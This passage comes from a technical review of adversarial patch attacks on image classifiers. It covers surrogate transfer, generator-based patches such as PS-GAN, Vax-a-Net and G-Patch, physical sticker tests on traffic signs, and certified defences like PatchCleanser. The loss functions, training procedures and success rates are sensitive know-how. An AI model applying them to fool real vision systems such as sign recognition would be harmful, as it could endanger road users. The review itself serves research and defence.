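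In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on images that all looked mislabelled. They altered each training image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it another class, then relabelled it as that class. They chose the new class at random in one version, and in another they gave all images from the same original class the same new class, so every dog might be labelled a cat. A network that learned from the visible dogs would then classify the dogs in the test set as cats. Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless report good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, which the networks could have learned only from the slight alterations.

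This is strong evidence that adversarial changes can contain real information about a class, and that a second network can learn it. It doesn't establish how much of the transfer between two given models comes from such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use these features.

The experiment also allowed only small changes, whereas a patch can replace every pixel in its region. Δ(x) is therefore a different set, and features that survive faint noise may not survive a patch. A patch could also contain features that people recognise, such as the outline of the target object. A patch built from features that most models associate with the target should transfer better than one that exploits a peculiarity of the surrogate, but gradient descent on a surrogate cannot distinguish between them.

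### Overfitting to the surrogate

The 2026 review has tests of this problem on newer models. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate for 1,000 images and tested more than a hundred published attacks under common settings. The victims included vision transformers such as ViT and Swin, which divide an image into tiles and learn how the tiles relate, whereas convolutional networks slide small filters over it. These are untargeted success rates for changes to the whole image:

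| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten smaller steps (I-FGSM) | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Search for flat regions of the loss (MEF) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| Random changes to image and surrogate (OPS) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

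Taking ten steps instead of one doubled success on the surrogate but reduced it on all three victims, because the extra steps fitted the image to ResNet-50 in particular. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, corrected much of this overfitting. MEF favours images whose neighbours also fool the surrogate, and OPS varies both the image and the surrogate during the attack. Brown and colleagues randomised the patch's position, scale and rotation for a different purpose, but this may also reduce overfitting to the surrogate.

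Plain attacks transferred much worse to transformers than to VGG-16, but OPS nearly closed that gap for untargeted attacks. Poor transfer from a plain attack therefore doesn't prove that the surrogate and victim are too different for attacks to transfer.

Targeted attacks remain less reliable. L2T, which learns a combination of image transformations at each step, had the highest average in the review's comparison of input transformations. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, it reached the chosen class in 80.5% of cases on VGG-16, 84.3% on Swin and 41.5% on ViT, far above the 0% to 4% of 2016. Wang and colleagues name a different attack, Everywhere, as the best in this comparison, but L2T has higher rates on nearly every model in their own figures. OPS reached the target on ViT in only 13.0% of cases, despite its untargeted rate of 90.6%. On an adversarially trained model, L2T succeeded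 in only 0.2% of cases, compared with 45.2% for OPS.

The review also retested the ensemble method of Liu and colleagues, apparently with four convolutional networks as surrogates. Its targeted success rate on four transformer-based models was between 0.0% and 0.9%, which suggests that adding surrogates is not enough if they are all of one kind.

Wang and colleagues criticise the field for unfair comparisons. They found that several attacks did no better than earlier ones under the same settings. VMI-FGSM averaged 52.7% across the models and defences, while two later attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Some researchers had compared input-transforming attacks only with weaker attacks that don't transform the input. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks within a category, reporting how much computation each attack needs, and using current versions of the models,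 since newer ResNet weights are more robust.

Their own untargeted figures also need care, because even the weakest attacks scored about 40% on the adversarially trained model. This suggests that the model already misclassified roughly that share of the images without any attack.

All these attacks change the whole image, so their success rates do not apply to patches. The ten patches in ImageNet-Patch averaged only 4% targeted success on unseen models, although they were made with older surrogates and a simpler method.

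### What a generator changes

Direct optimisation can move each pixel of the patch independently. A generator can only change the patch by changing its weights, and each weight usually affects many pixels. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the patch with respect to the weights, a small training step of size η changes the patch by about η J Jᵀ g_s. The victim's gain is then

η g_v · (J Jᵀ g_s)

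The generator therefore filters the surrogate's gradient before it reaches the patch. If a generator could only brighten or darken the two pixels of the earlier example together, the surrogate's gradient of (1, 2) would move both by 0.71 in a step of length 1. Compared with direct optimisation, the gain rises from 1.79 to 2.12 on the victim with gradient (2, 1), and from 0 to 0.71 on the victim with gradient (2, -1). A generator could thus transfer better than direct optimisation if it filters out the surrogate's peculiarities, but would transfer worse if it filters out useful directions.

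The example was built to favour smooth patches, and real results are mixed. TIM, one of the attacks in the review, smooths the surrogate's gradient by blending neighbouring pixels. Smoothing raised the attack's success rate from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images before classifying them, but lowered it from 28.1% to 19.0% against an undefended Swin. The effect of a generator's filtering therefore has to be measured on the victim in question.

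### Unknown preprocessing

Even a surrogate with the same weights as the victim can give misleading gradients if the two preprocess images differently. Most systems crop and resize an image before classifying it. If the surrogate computes f(A_s(x)) and the victim computes f(A_v(x)), where A_s and A_v are their different preprocessing steps, the gradients with respect to x differ even though f is the same.

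Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*. They altered 3,000 photographs of 300 people so that ArcFace, a face-recognition model, would no longer match them to the right person. ArcFace was both the surrogate and the victim, and only the image preparation differed, mainly the face detector that decides where to crop.

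When Croft and colleagues built and tested three attacks with the same detector, the attacks succeeded in 99% to 100% of cases. With mismatched detectors, the rate fell as low as 22%, though many mismatches lowered it only slightly. One of the attacks, LowKey, succeeded in 66% of cases when built with MTCNN and tested with OpenCV's detector, but in 94% when the two detectors were swapped. The resizing method hardly mattered. Optimising each image over several detectors and resizing methods improved transfer by up to 27%.

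These were faint changes to faces, and a patch trained at random positions and scales should tolerate some differences in cropping. Karmon and colleagues' patches for a fixed position would not, because moving them by a single pixel made them fail.

The file format can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues note that several studies test adversarial images as floating-point numbers, which an ordinary image file cannot store exactly. They recommend saving every image as a PNG or JPG before the test. This also matters for patch generators, because they output floating-point numbers but the victim receives only the rounded or compressed version.

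## PS-GAN: turning a seed patch into an adversarial one

Traffic signs in many cities carry stickers and scrawls, so a doodle on a sign may not look suspicious. *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches* (Liu, Liu et al., 2019) tries to exploit this. Its system, PS-GAN, takes a seed patch, such as a doodle of an aircraft carrier, and alters it so that a classifier misreads the sign. The attack is untargeted, and it is semi-white-box because the generator learns from the victim classifier's gradients. Some later work nevertheless calls it black-box and targeted.

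### Four networks and one objective

The generator G is a small U-Net. Four layers each halve the width and height of the 16-by-16-pixel seed patch, leaving a single point with 128 values, and four more layers enlarge it again. Liu and colleagues describe both the seed patch and the image as inputs, but in their formulas and algorithm G receives only the seed. The image influences the patch through the losses during training, and afterwards it affects only where the patch goes.

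The discriminator D receives a whole image of 128 by 128 pixels and estimates whether it is clean or patched. The victim F classifies the patched image. A Grad-CAM map from a VGG16 network determines the patch's position. Liu and colleagues retrained this VGG16 for each dataset and used it even when the victim was a different network. PS-GAN therefore always uses the victim's gradients to generate the patch's pixels, even when a surrogate determines the position.

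Write s for the seed patch. The patched image x' follows the patch equation, with G(s) as the patch and the mask at the position that Grad-CAM selects. The three losses are:

L_GAN = E[ log D(s, x) ] + E[ log(1 - D(s, x')) ]

L_patch = E ‖G(s) - s‖

L_adv = E[ log P(y | x') ]

P(y | x') is the probability that F gives to the true label y. The full objective is

min_G max_D  L_GAN + λ L_patch + γ L_adv

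Liu and colleagues set γ to 1 and λ between 0.002 and 0.005.

The first two losses both concern appearance, but they favor somewhat different patches. L_patch is lowest when the patch equals the doodle. L_GAN favors a patch that blends into the sign, because D's real training examples are signs without doodles.

L_adv is the cross-entropy for the true label with its sign reversed, so lowering it makes the victim less likely to classify the image correctly. Its gradient with respect to the victim's raw score for the true class is 1 - P(y | x'), which is 0.01 when the victim gives the true label 99% probability and 0.99 when it gives it 1%. The gradient is therefore largest on images where the patch already fools the victim, the opposite of the targeted cross-entropy used by Brown and colleagues.

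Liu and colleagues state that F can be any network whose last two layers are accessible. The loss uses only those layers, but its gradient must pass back through every layer of F to reach the patch, so an attacker training G this way needs access to the whole network.

The PS-GAN paper also says that its method "differs widely" from a conditional GAN, although it accepts that the seed patch could be treated as the condition. The first reason it gives is that the generator, G, uses no random noise apart from dropout, which switches off some of its units at random. The second is that two networks guide G: the victim and a discriminator, D, that separates clean images from attacked ones. Neither reason excludes PS-GAN from the broader sense of the term, in which an image can be the condition. In the paper's formula, D even receives the seed patch, as a conditional discriminator would.

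### The training loop

Training alternates between D and G, and the victim's weights never change:

1. Draw 64 images and 64 seed patches.
2. Run the seeds through G, and find a position on each image with Grad-CAM.
3. Paste every patch onto every image, which gives 4,096 patched images.
4. Update D to separate patched images from clean ones, with G fixed. Do steps 1 to 4 k times.
5. Draw new images and seeds, find the positions, and update G to lower the full objective, with D fixed.

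Step 3 applies each patch to many images at once, as in direct optimisation of a reusable patch, but the loop includes no random rotation or scaling. In the supplement to *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches* (2019), k is 1 and training uses WGAN-GP, a more stable variant of the GAN loss, so the logarithmic form of L_GAN is probably not exactly the loss used. Training took 250 epochs, and the trained G generates a patch in about a tenth of a second.

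### What resemblance costs

Liu and colleagues tested PS-GAN on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), using 20 classes of sign and 20 classes of doodle from QuickDraw, a public collection of drawings. On ImageNet they attacked pictures of monkeys, dining tables, dogs and cats, with apples, oranges and baseballs as seeds. Every patch covered about 1.6% of the image. They report the victim's remaining accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

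| Patch | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 87.6% |
| Unaltered seed patch | 85.6% | 67.6% |
| PS-GAN, resemblance enforced | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| PS-GAN, resemblance barely enforced | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Brown and colleagues' method | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| LaVAN | 3.1% | 4.7% |

The victim model on GTSRB was VY, a small network designed for traffic signs. For ImageNet, Liu and colleagues name VY in one place and VGG16 in another. VGG16 is more likely, because their supplement lists VY only for traffic signs.

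The plain seed patch is a useful control that many patch papers leave out. On GTSRB it lowers the victim model's accuracy by only 4 points, so the generator's alterations cause nearly all of the fall to 12.5%. On ImageNet an ordinary picture of a fruit or a ball lowers accuracy by 20 points, almost a third of the total fall.

PS-GAN is weaker than both directly optimised patches when its patches have to resemble their seeds. When Liu and colleagues relax that requirement, it beats both on GTSRB but only ties with LaVAN on ImageNet. The GTSRB lead is doubtful because 1.5%, 3.1% and 4.7% match, after rounding, one, two and three images out of 64, which is also the batch size. If the test used only 64 images, each method differs from the next by one image.

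The compared patches also differ in both how they were generated and where they were placed. PS-GAN places its patches at the peak of an attention map, whereas some of the baseline patches landed outside the traffic sign. A directly optimised patch in PS-GAN's position might have done better than 3.1%.

Liu and colleagues show how one doodle patch changes as they allow more distortion. The victim model's accuracy falls from 85.6% with the untouched doodle to 12.5%, 10.9%, 7.8% and finally 1.5%, by which point the doodle has visibly deteriorated. Most of the drop comes at the first step, so a patch that stays fairly faithful to the original can be effective against this model.

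The same trade-off appears without a generator. Wang and Wang (2023), in *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch*, ran gradient descent directly on patches kept within a set distance of a real picture, and success rose as they increased that distance. When each pixel could change by up to 16 brightness levels, their larger patches exceeded 90% untargeted white-box success on four ImageNet classifiers. They also judged PS-GAN's patches less realistic than real scrawls.

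### Transfer among seven small classifiers

To test transfer, Liu and colleagues trained PS-GAN through each of seven traffic-sign classifiers and tried the patches on all seven. Three are versions of VY and three are versions of VGG16. Within each group, one version has a different activation function (leaky ReLU or tanh) and another learned from separate training images. The seventh is a ResNet. Rows show the victim, columns the model that supplied the gradients, and the figures are again remaining accuracy:

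| Victim | From VY | From VGG16 | From VY, leaky ReLU | From VGG16, tanh | From VY, other data | From VGG16, other data | From ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VY | 12.5% | 1.6% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 9.4% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| VGG16 | 25.0% | 31.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 37.5% | 15.6% |
| VY, leaky ReLU | 37.5% | 15.6% | 7.8% | 32.8% | 14.1% | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| VGG16, tanh | 12.5% | 37.5% | 23.4% | 34.4% | 25.0% | 34.4% | 21.9% |
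| VY, other data | 15.6% | 1.6% | 12.5% | 7.8% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| VGG16, other data | 31.3% | 31.3% | 29.7% | 25.0% | 28.1% | 31.4% | 26.6% |
| ResNet | 37.5% | 34.4% | 26.6% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 21.9% | 34.4% |

Training through the victim does not appear to be an advantage, since most figures on the diagonal are not the lowest in their rows. Leaving aside two differences of 0.1 points, 28 of the 42 transferred attacks did more damage than the attack trained on the victim. Accuracy averages 23.7% on the diagonal and 20.4% elsewhere. Against VY, all six transferred attacks reduced accuracy below the 12.5% reached by the attack trained with VY's own gradients.

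This is surprising, because the most effective small step against a model follows that model's own gradient. Chance may explain part of it. Liu and colleagues report 640 test inputs, but 47 of the 49 figures are multiples of 1/64 after rounding, which would be very unlikely with 640 images. With 64 images, a measured accuracy of 25% has a standard error of about 5 points. A bad training run may also have contributed, since the generator trained through VY did worst on the other models too, leaving them at 26.6% accuracy on average. Liu and colleagues give one figure per pair and report no repeated runs.

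The PS-GAN paper attributes stronger patches to more complex source networks, citing VGG16's success against VY. The ResNet fits this explanation, as it was the best source, with an average of 13.6%. But patches trained through VY left VGG16 at 25.0%, lower than the 31.3% left by VGG16's own patches. Demontis and colleagues found the opposite tendency: within each kind of model, the simpler version was usually the better surrogate.

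Under transferred attacks, accuracy depends more on the victim than on the source. It averages 4.2% for VY and 9.1% for the VY trained on other data, compared with 26% to 29% for the three VGG16 networks and 30.5% for the ResNet. VGG16's patches may therefore look so strong against VY because VY is easy to fool.

Weakness alone cannot explain the results, though, because VY still classified 85.6% of images correctly with an ordinary doodle on them. The transferred patches must therefore contain something adversarial that works across models. Liu and colleagues showed this for small classifiers trained for the same task, six of them versions of two designs, when any wrong answer counts as a success. They don't report the other six models' accuracy on clean images or on images with plain doodles, so readers cannot calculate how much the attack itself contributed there.

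They also didn't test Brown and colleagues' patches or LaVAN's on unseen models in this experiment, so it provides no evidence that a generator transfers better than direct optimisation. The 2022 survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* nevertheless describes PS-GAN as transferring well across network structures.

### A real speed-limit sign

For a physical test, Liu and colleagues photographed a "Speed Limit 20" sign from five angles and at distances of 1, 3 and 5 metres. The classifier labelled it correctly in 86.7% of the photos. They then trained PS-GAN further, printed four patches made from aircraft-carrier doodles, stuck them on the sign and photographed it again. Accuracy fell to 17.2% on average.

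Liu and colleagues report 86.7% accuracy on 64 photos without patches, which is slightly inconsistent because 55 correct answers out of 64 would be 85.9% and 56 would be 87.5%. The figure does fit 13 out of 15, which would be one photo for each combination of angle and distance. The fall in accuracy is too large for this to matter much.

Two omissions matter more. They did not photograph the sign with unaltered doodles on it, although the digital control suggests that these would have had little effect. They also do not name the classifier, so it may have been VY again. They tested a classifier on photographs of one sign, so the result does not extend to a car's object detector.

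### A chain of GANs trained on a single image

PS-GAN needs many images for training. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020) reduced this to one image in *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image*. Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021) extended the work in *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes the single-image method as PS-GAN's process repeated for a series of generator-discriminator pairs.

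The attacker first uses Grad-CAM to pick the most sensitive region of the image, then makes several smaller copies of the image. The first generator turns random noise into a coarse patch for the smallest copy. Each later generator enlarges the previous patch, adds fresh noise and refines the result, while its discriminator compares the patched image with the original at that size. Once a generator and its discriminator finish training, their weights stay fixed and the next pair starts training.

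The loss for each pair is

L = L_adv + α L_GAN + β L_rec + γ L_tv

L_tv penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the patch smooth. L_rec is the squared distance between the patch and the part of the image it covers, because the patch should look like the background it replaces rather than like a doodle. Its pixels can still differ from the original by up to about 200 of the 255 brightness levels, far more than in an ordinary invisible attack.

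Each chain is trained on one image, so it can produce many patches for that image but has not learned to attack others. The attacker has to train a new chain for every image, with 2,000 epochs per scale in the 2020 version, and so loses much of the convenience of a generator.

In 2021, Bai and colleagues trained chains for 100 ImageNet pictures, with Inception v3 as the white-box victim, and generated 1,000 patches from each. The patches measured 40 by 40 pixels, less than 2% of the image, and 99.58% of them succeeded. They then tested the same patches on models that had supplied no gradients, and compared the method with three earlier ones. These are untargeted success rates:

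| Method | Inception v3 | MNASNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' method | 56.94% | 72.59% | 97.20% |
| LaVAN | 48.33% | 83.30% | 99.00% |
| PS-GAN | 88.01% | 83.54% | 99.50% |
| Chain of GANs | 99.58% | 83.68% | 99.25% |

The chain's patches also reached 90.46% on MobileNetV2, and 60.18% and 79.52% on adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 and MobileNetV2.

The baselines raise doubts about the seemingly excellent transfer results. LaVAN succeeded twice as often on GoogLeNet as on Inception v3, although Inception v3 was the white-box model. Luo and colleagues had attributed their own success on GoogLeNet to its similarity to Inception v3, since both contain inception modules, but similarity cannot explain a higher success rate on GoogLeNet. The chain's success rate on GoogLeNet also stays between 99.19% and 99.36% for all ten image classes, from zebras to tables,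 which suggests that the result hardly depends on the image or the patch.

GoogLeNet may have misclassified many of these images before the attack, perhaps because the preprocessing didn't match. This is a guess, because Bai and colleagues don't report the unseen models' accuracy without patches. The patches in ImageNet-Patch covered more than twice as much of the image, yet GoogLeNet's accuracy was still 46.9%. The differences on MNASNet are also tiny, except for Brown and colleagues' method, so the chain has no clear advantage in transfer over PS-GAN or LaVAN.

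The LaVAN baseline's 48% success rate looks low for an untargeted attack, since Karmon and colleagues had succeeded in about three-quarters of their targeted attempts on the same network with patches of almost the same size.

The chain's main improvement is in appearance. Bai and colleagues asked people to mark every image where they noticed a synthetic patch, and collected 102 answer sheets. Participants marked 93.63% of the images with a patch made by Brown and colleagues' method, 89.90% of those with a PS-GAN patch and 36.96% of those with a patch from the chain. They also marked 12.15% of the untouched images, so some of the 36.96% were probably lucky guesses. In a second survey, participants graded how natural images looked from 1 to 4. PS-GAN averaged 1.9, the chain 3.1 and untouched images 3.5.

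PS-GAN's patches were thus almost as easy to spot as undisguised patches. The survey was a somewhat unfair test of PS-GAN, because it measured whether people could see the patches, which only had to look harmless. A driver may notice a scrawl on a sign without suspecting an attack.

The chain's patches were less effective when printed. Bai and colleagues trained on photos of five street signs, added a loss that favours printable colours, and stuck the printed patches on the signs. Inception v3 failed to recognise the sign in 60 of 162 photos, or 37%.

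Direct optimisation has since produced patches that are even harder to see. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) starts from the image's own pixels and changes mainly their brightness, in textured areas where people notice changes less. With full access to four ImageNet classifiers, it reached the target class "toaster" in 99.1% to 99.6% of cases. The 28 observers, all with a background in machine learning, picked out the attacked image in only 4.2% of pairs. However, these patches covered 14% of the image. On one classifier, a Swin transformer, success fell from 99.4% to 72.2% when the patch covered 2%, about the size that PS-GAN and the chain used. The smaller patches were also easier to see.

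## Generators trained with the classifier as discriminator: Vax-a-Net and G-Patch

PS-GAN trains its generator with both a discriminator for appearance and the victim classifier for the attack. Vax-a-Net and G-Patch use only the classifier, which they call the discriminator even though it does not separate real images from fakes. Training does not reward natural-looking patches, so the generator only has to change the classifier's prediction.

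*Vax-a-Net* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2020) presents a defence that uses adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. This is practical when the attacks are faint changes to the whole image, because a single gradient step can produce them. Optimising a patch directly can take several minutes, which is far too slow when training needs new patches for every batch. *Vax-a-Net* therefore trains a generator that produces a patch in less than a second.

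### One generator for several target classes

The generator G receives a list of random numbers z and the target class c, written as a one-hot vector (a single 1 among zeros). Five layers turn this input into an image of 64 by 64 pixels, and a circular mask makes it round. The system then rotates the patch by up to 45 degrees, scales it to between 1% and 25% of the photograph and pastes it at a random position. The loss for G is

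L_G = E [ CE( f(A(G(z, c), x, l, r)), c ) ]

CE is the cross-entropy, and A pastes the patch at position l with rotation and scale r. This is the objective of Brown and colleagues, except that G(z, c) replaces the patch and the average also covers noise and target classes.

In the conditional GAN of Mirza and Osindero, the discriminator receives the label as well as the image. Here the classifier f receives only the image, and the label enters through the loss. This is enough to make G use the label, because with ten target classes, a generator that always produced the same patch could succeed for only one class in ten. Nothing similar makes G use the noise, so it may produce much the same patch for a class every time. Gittings and colleagues don't measure how much the patches for each class vary.

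For the first 500 epochs, the classifier's weights stay fixed and only G learns. G reaches a targeted success rate of about 80% on the training images. This rate includes patches as small as 1% of the image, so it isn't comparable with rates for a single larger size. The patches look like abstract versions of the target object in striking colours.

### Hardening the classifier

After those 500 epochs, training alternates between G and the classifier for each batch. The classifier's loss is

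L_f = E [ CE(f(x'), y) + CE(f(x), y) + 2 CE(f(w), c) ]

x' is the patched image, y is its true label and w is an ordinary photograph of the target class. The first term rewards the correct answer despite the patch, and the second preserves accuracy on clean images. Without the third, the classifier could defeat every "wallaby" patch by never answering "wallaby".

Gittings and colleagues aim to train a classifier that the generator can no longer fool, whereas an ordinary GAN is trained to obtain the generator. Their method needs the classifier's gradients, but this is not a drawback for defenders, who have full access to their own models.

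They tested the hardened networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with two attacks that had played no part in the training. The results for VGG-19 under the attack of Brown and colleagues were:

| Network attacked | Network used to make the patch | Target class, 10% patch | Correct class, 10% patch | Target class, 25% patch | Correct class, 25% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 91.0% | 4.1% | 99.0% | 0.6% |
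| Hardened (D) | Hardened | 5.3% | 41.0% | 38.5% | 14.7% |
| Hardened (U) | Original | 1.2% | 64.2% | 3.1% | 49.5% |

(D) marks patches made on the defended network, which is a white-box attack, and (U) marks patches made on the undefended network, which is a transfer attack with that network as the surrogate. The (U) patches hardly ever reach their target on the defended network, even though it has the same architecture and its training started from the undefended network's weights. Reporting only (U) would make the defence look almost complete, even against patches covering a quarter of the image. At that size, an attacker using the defended network's own gradients succeeds more than twelve times as often.

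The low targeted rates do not include many other errors. In the (D) test with 10% patches, the hardened network gave the target class in 5.3% of cases but was wrong in 59.0%. The original VGG-19 misclassifies about 31% of these photographs without a patch, so the attack still caused many additional errors. With 25% patches, the hardened network was wrong in 85.3% of cases. Some of these errors must come from occlusion, since the patch can cover much of the object.

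Gittings and colleagues compared their hardening method with two defences that clean the image before classification. With these defences, VGG-19 still predicted the target class in 51.6% and 55.3% of cases when attacked with 10% patches. Those patches were trained on the undefended network, so the comparable figure for hardening is the 1.2% in the (U) row. Both defences also reduced VGG-19's accuracy on clean images from 69.2% to below 50%, whereas Gittings and colleagues report that hardening preserved it. Hardening takes two to three hours and does not slow the classifier afterwards.

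The tests have two important gaps. Training and testing used the same ten target classes, so the main results don't show how well the network would resist a patch for one of the other 990. Both test attacks make one patch for many images. An attacker who optimises a patch for a single photograph has an easier task, and might do better than 5.3%. According to *IPG* (2025), a later method for adversarial training with patches, a model trained in this way may resist only the kinds of patch it saw in training. Varying the patches' position and size at random reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

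In a physical test, Gittings and colleagues took 126 photographs of objects with a printed "potpie" patch on or near them. The original network classified 84 as "potpie" and 9 correctly, while the hardened network classified 5 as "potpie" and 71 correctly. The paper reports attack success rates of 90.3% and 6.6%, but these exclude photographs that received any other label. Over all 126 photographs, the rates are 66.7% and 4.0%.

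### G-Patch: a generator used to make one patch

Earlier patch attacks on vision transformers replaced whole tiles of the input, often 16 by 16 pixels, and shifting the patch by a single pixel could make the attack fail. In *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, Shao (2023) designed a patch called G-Patch to work at any position.

The generator, a network of five convolutional layers, turns random noise into a patch. Its last step is k tanh(v) + k, where v is the raw output, so with k = 0.5 every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. A second component pastes the patch onto an image at a random position, without rotating or scaling it. The victim classifies the patched image x', and training raises log P(t | x'), the log-probability of the target class t. The victim's weights never change. The generator has no class input, so each new target requires retraining.

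Shao trained each version for 40 epochs and kept the patch that performed best. The generator is therefore a way of optimising one patch, not a source of many. These are targeted success rates over images that the victim had classified correctly, which were 224 by 224 pixels:

| Patch size | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 by 48 (4.6% of the image) | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
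| 64 by 64 (8.2%) | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80 by 80 (12.8%) | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

Shao describes the result on ViT-B/16 as over 90% success with a patch covering about 10% of the image, which is slightly generous because only the largest patch passed 90%. Enlarging the patch from 48 to 64 pixels raised success on ViT-B/16 tenfold. Shao gives one success rate per model and patch size and doesn't report how it varies with the target class, which made a large difference in Karmon and colleagues' results.

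The patches tolerate some changes in appearance. Shifting the colours of an 80-pixel patch lowered its success rate on ViT-B/16 only from 91.6% to about 91%. Shao photographed printed patches indoors and outdoors and showed successful examples, but did not report a success rate for the printed patches.

It is unclear how much the generator contributes, because G-Patch differs from the earlier attacks on transformers in both its generator and its random placement, and Shao doesn't test them separately. Random placement alone may be enough, as it was for Karmon and colleagues, who made their patches robust to position without a generator.

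The Vax-a-Net experiments provide a rough comparison, although on convolutional networks, between optimising a patch's pixels directly and optimising a network that outputs the patch. Gittings and colleagues' own earlier attack also uses a network, while the attack of Brown and colleagues optimises the pixels. With 10% patches on undefended networks, using a network helped on VGG-19, where it reached the target in 96.2% of cases, compared with 91.0% for Brown and colleagues' attack. It made almost no difference on the other two networks (87.1% compared with 88.0%, and 88.1% compared with 88.4%).

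Shao also states that the patches transfer poorly between models, and explains this by how different they look. The patch for Swin-B/16 does not resemble those for the two ViTs. The paper contains no transfer rates, and appearance is weak evidence because two patches can look different and still both raise the target's score on a third model.

### Why a frozen victim is still a white-box victim

Both papers fix the classifier's weights while the generator learns, at least at first, but the generator still learns from the classifier's gradients. Leaving out rotation and scaling, the gradient for the generator's weights W is

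∇_W L = Jᵀ ( m * ∇_{x'} L )

J contains the derivatives of the patch with respect to W, and m is the mask. The attacker has both, but backpropagation needs the classifier's weights to compute the last factor. Both systems therefore need white-box access during training, which makes the attacks semi-white-box.

To turn either method into a transfer-only attack, the attacker would compute ∇_{x'} L on a surrogate. The code would hardly change, but the training success rate would measure performance on the surrogate and be of little use for judging performance on the victim. The attacker would also have to choose the final patch without the victim. Shao keeps the best patch from 40 epochs, and testing patches on the victim to make that choice would make the attack query-based. The published rates, such as 97.1% on ViT-B/16, therefore can't be used to predict how well the same generator would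 perform if trained with a surrogate. Some later class-conditional generators use only surrogates.

Vax-a-Net's training curves suggest that its alternating phase did not help patches transfer, even though the generator had to fool a classifier that kept changing. As the classifier hardened, the patches' success against the original network became erratic and declined. The generator was also failing against the current classifier by then, so its patches may simply have been weak.

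### Defences that hold however the patch was made

Tests like those of Gittings and colleagues cover only the attacks that someone tried. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that attackers can substantially bypass most existing defences by tailoring attacks to them. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every patch up to a given size, wherever the attacker places it. The proof holds however the attacker made the patch, whether with a generator, direct optimisation, a surrogate model or full white-box access.

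The standard example is *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), which is designed to work with any image classifier. It uses a set of square masks, 36 by default, that are large enough and close enough together that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. For a 32 by 32 pixel patch in a 224 by 224 image, the paper's formula gives 64 by 64 masks.

1. Classify the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
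2. Otherwise, take each answer that differs from the majority, keep its mask in place and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all these answers agree with the first, return it.
3. If no answer passes step 2, return the majority answer.

The guarantee applies to an image if the classifier correctly labels the clean version under all 666 pairs of masks, including each mask paired with itself.

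An attacker who patches such an image can't make the defence return a wrong label. Step 1 can't return one because one mask removes the patch and restores the correct answer, so the answers can't all agree on a wrong one. Step 2 can't because, if a mask misses the patch and gives a wrong answer, one of the second masks removes the patch and breaks the agreement. Step 3 would need a wrong majority, but then the correct answer from the mask that removed the patch would already have passed step 2.

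Using a ViT-B/16, Xiang and colleagues' PatchCleanser defence certified 62.1% of ImageNet test images against patches covering 2% of the image, and accuracy without an attack was 83.9%. The certified share fell to 46.1% for patches of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for 112 by 112. G-Patch reached its target in 69.6% of cases on an undefended ViT-B/16 with 64-pixel patches. With PatchCleanser, no patch of that size could change the answer on the certified 46.1% of images, even if the attacker trained the patch through the whole defence.

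The defender must assume a maximum patch size and shape, and the guarantee fails if the real patch doesn't fit under a mask. Several patches are harder to handle than one. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 63.2% of them against one patch covering 2% of the image, but only 45.8% against two patches of 1% each.

Masks can also hide features needed for classification, such as the digits that distinguish 30, 50 and 80 speed-limit signs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of German traffic signs with normally trained classifiers. Training the classifiers on signs covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's masks raised the certified share to 53.5% for a small network and 60.0% for a ResNet-50. This method resembles Vax-a-Net's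 training, but it uses masks instead of generated patches, and the robustness of the certified signs is proven.

That guarantee covers patches of up to 20 by 20 pixels in a 128 by 128 image, which would include PS-GAN's 16-pixel doodles. Saxena and colleagues used 2,000 test images and trained each network once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

PatchCleanser was still a common baseline in 2025 and 2026. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certified defence to classifiers that assign several labels to one image. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim a much higher certified accuracy on ImageNet, 75.5% for 2% patches, with only one round of masks. Their masks cover every possible patch exactly six times. If the predictions on the masked images disagree and some class appears exactly six times, the defence returns that class.

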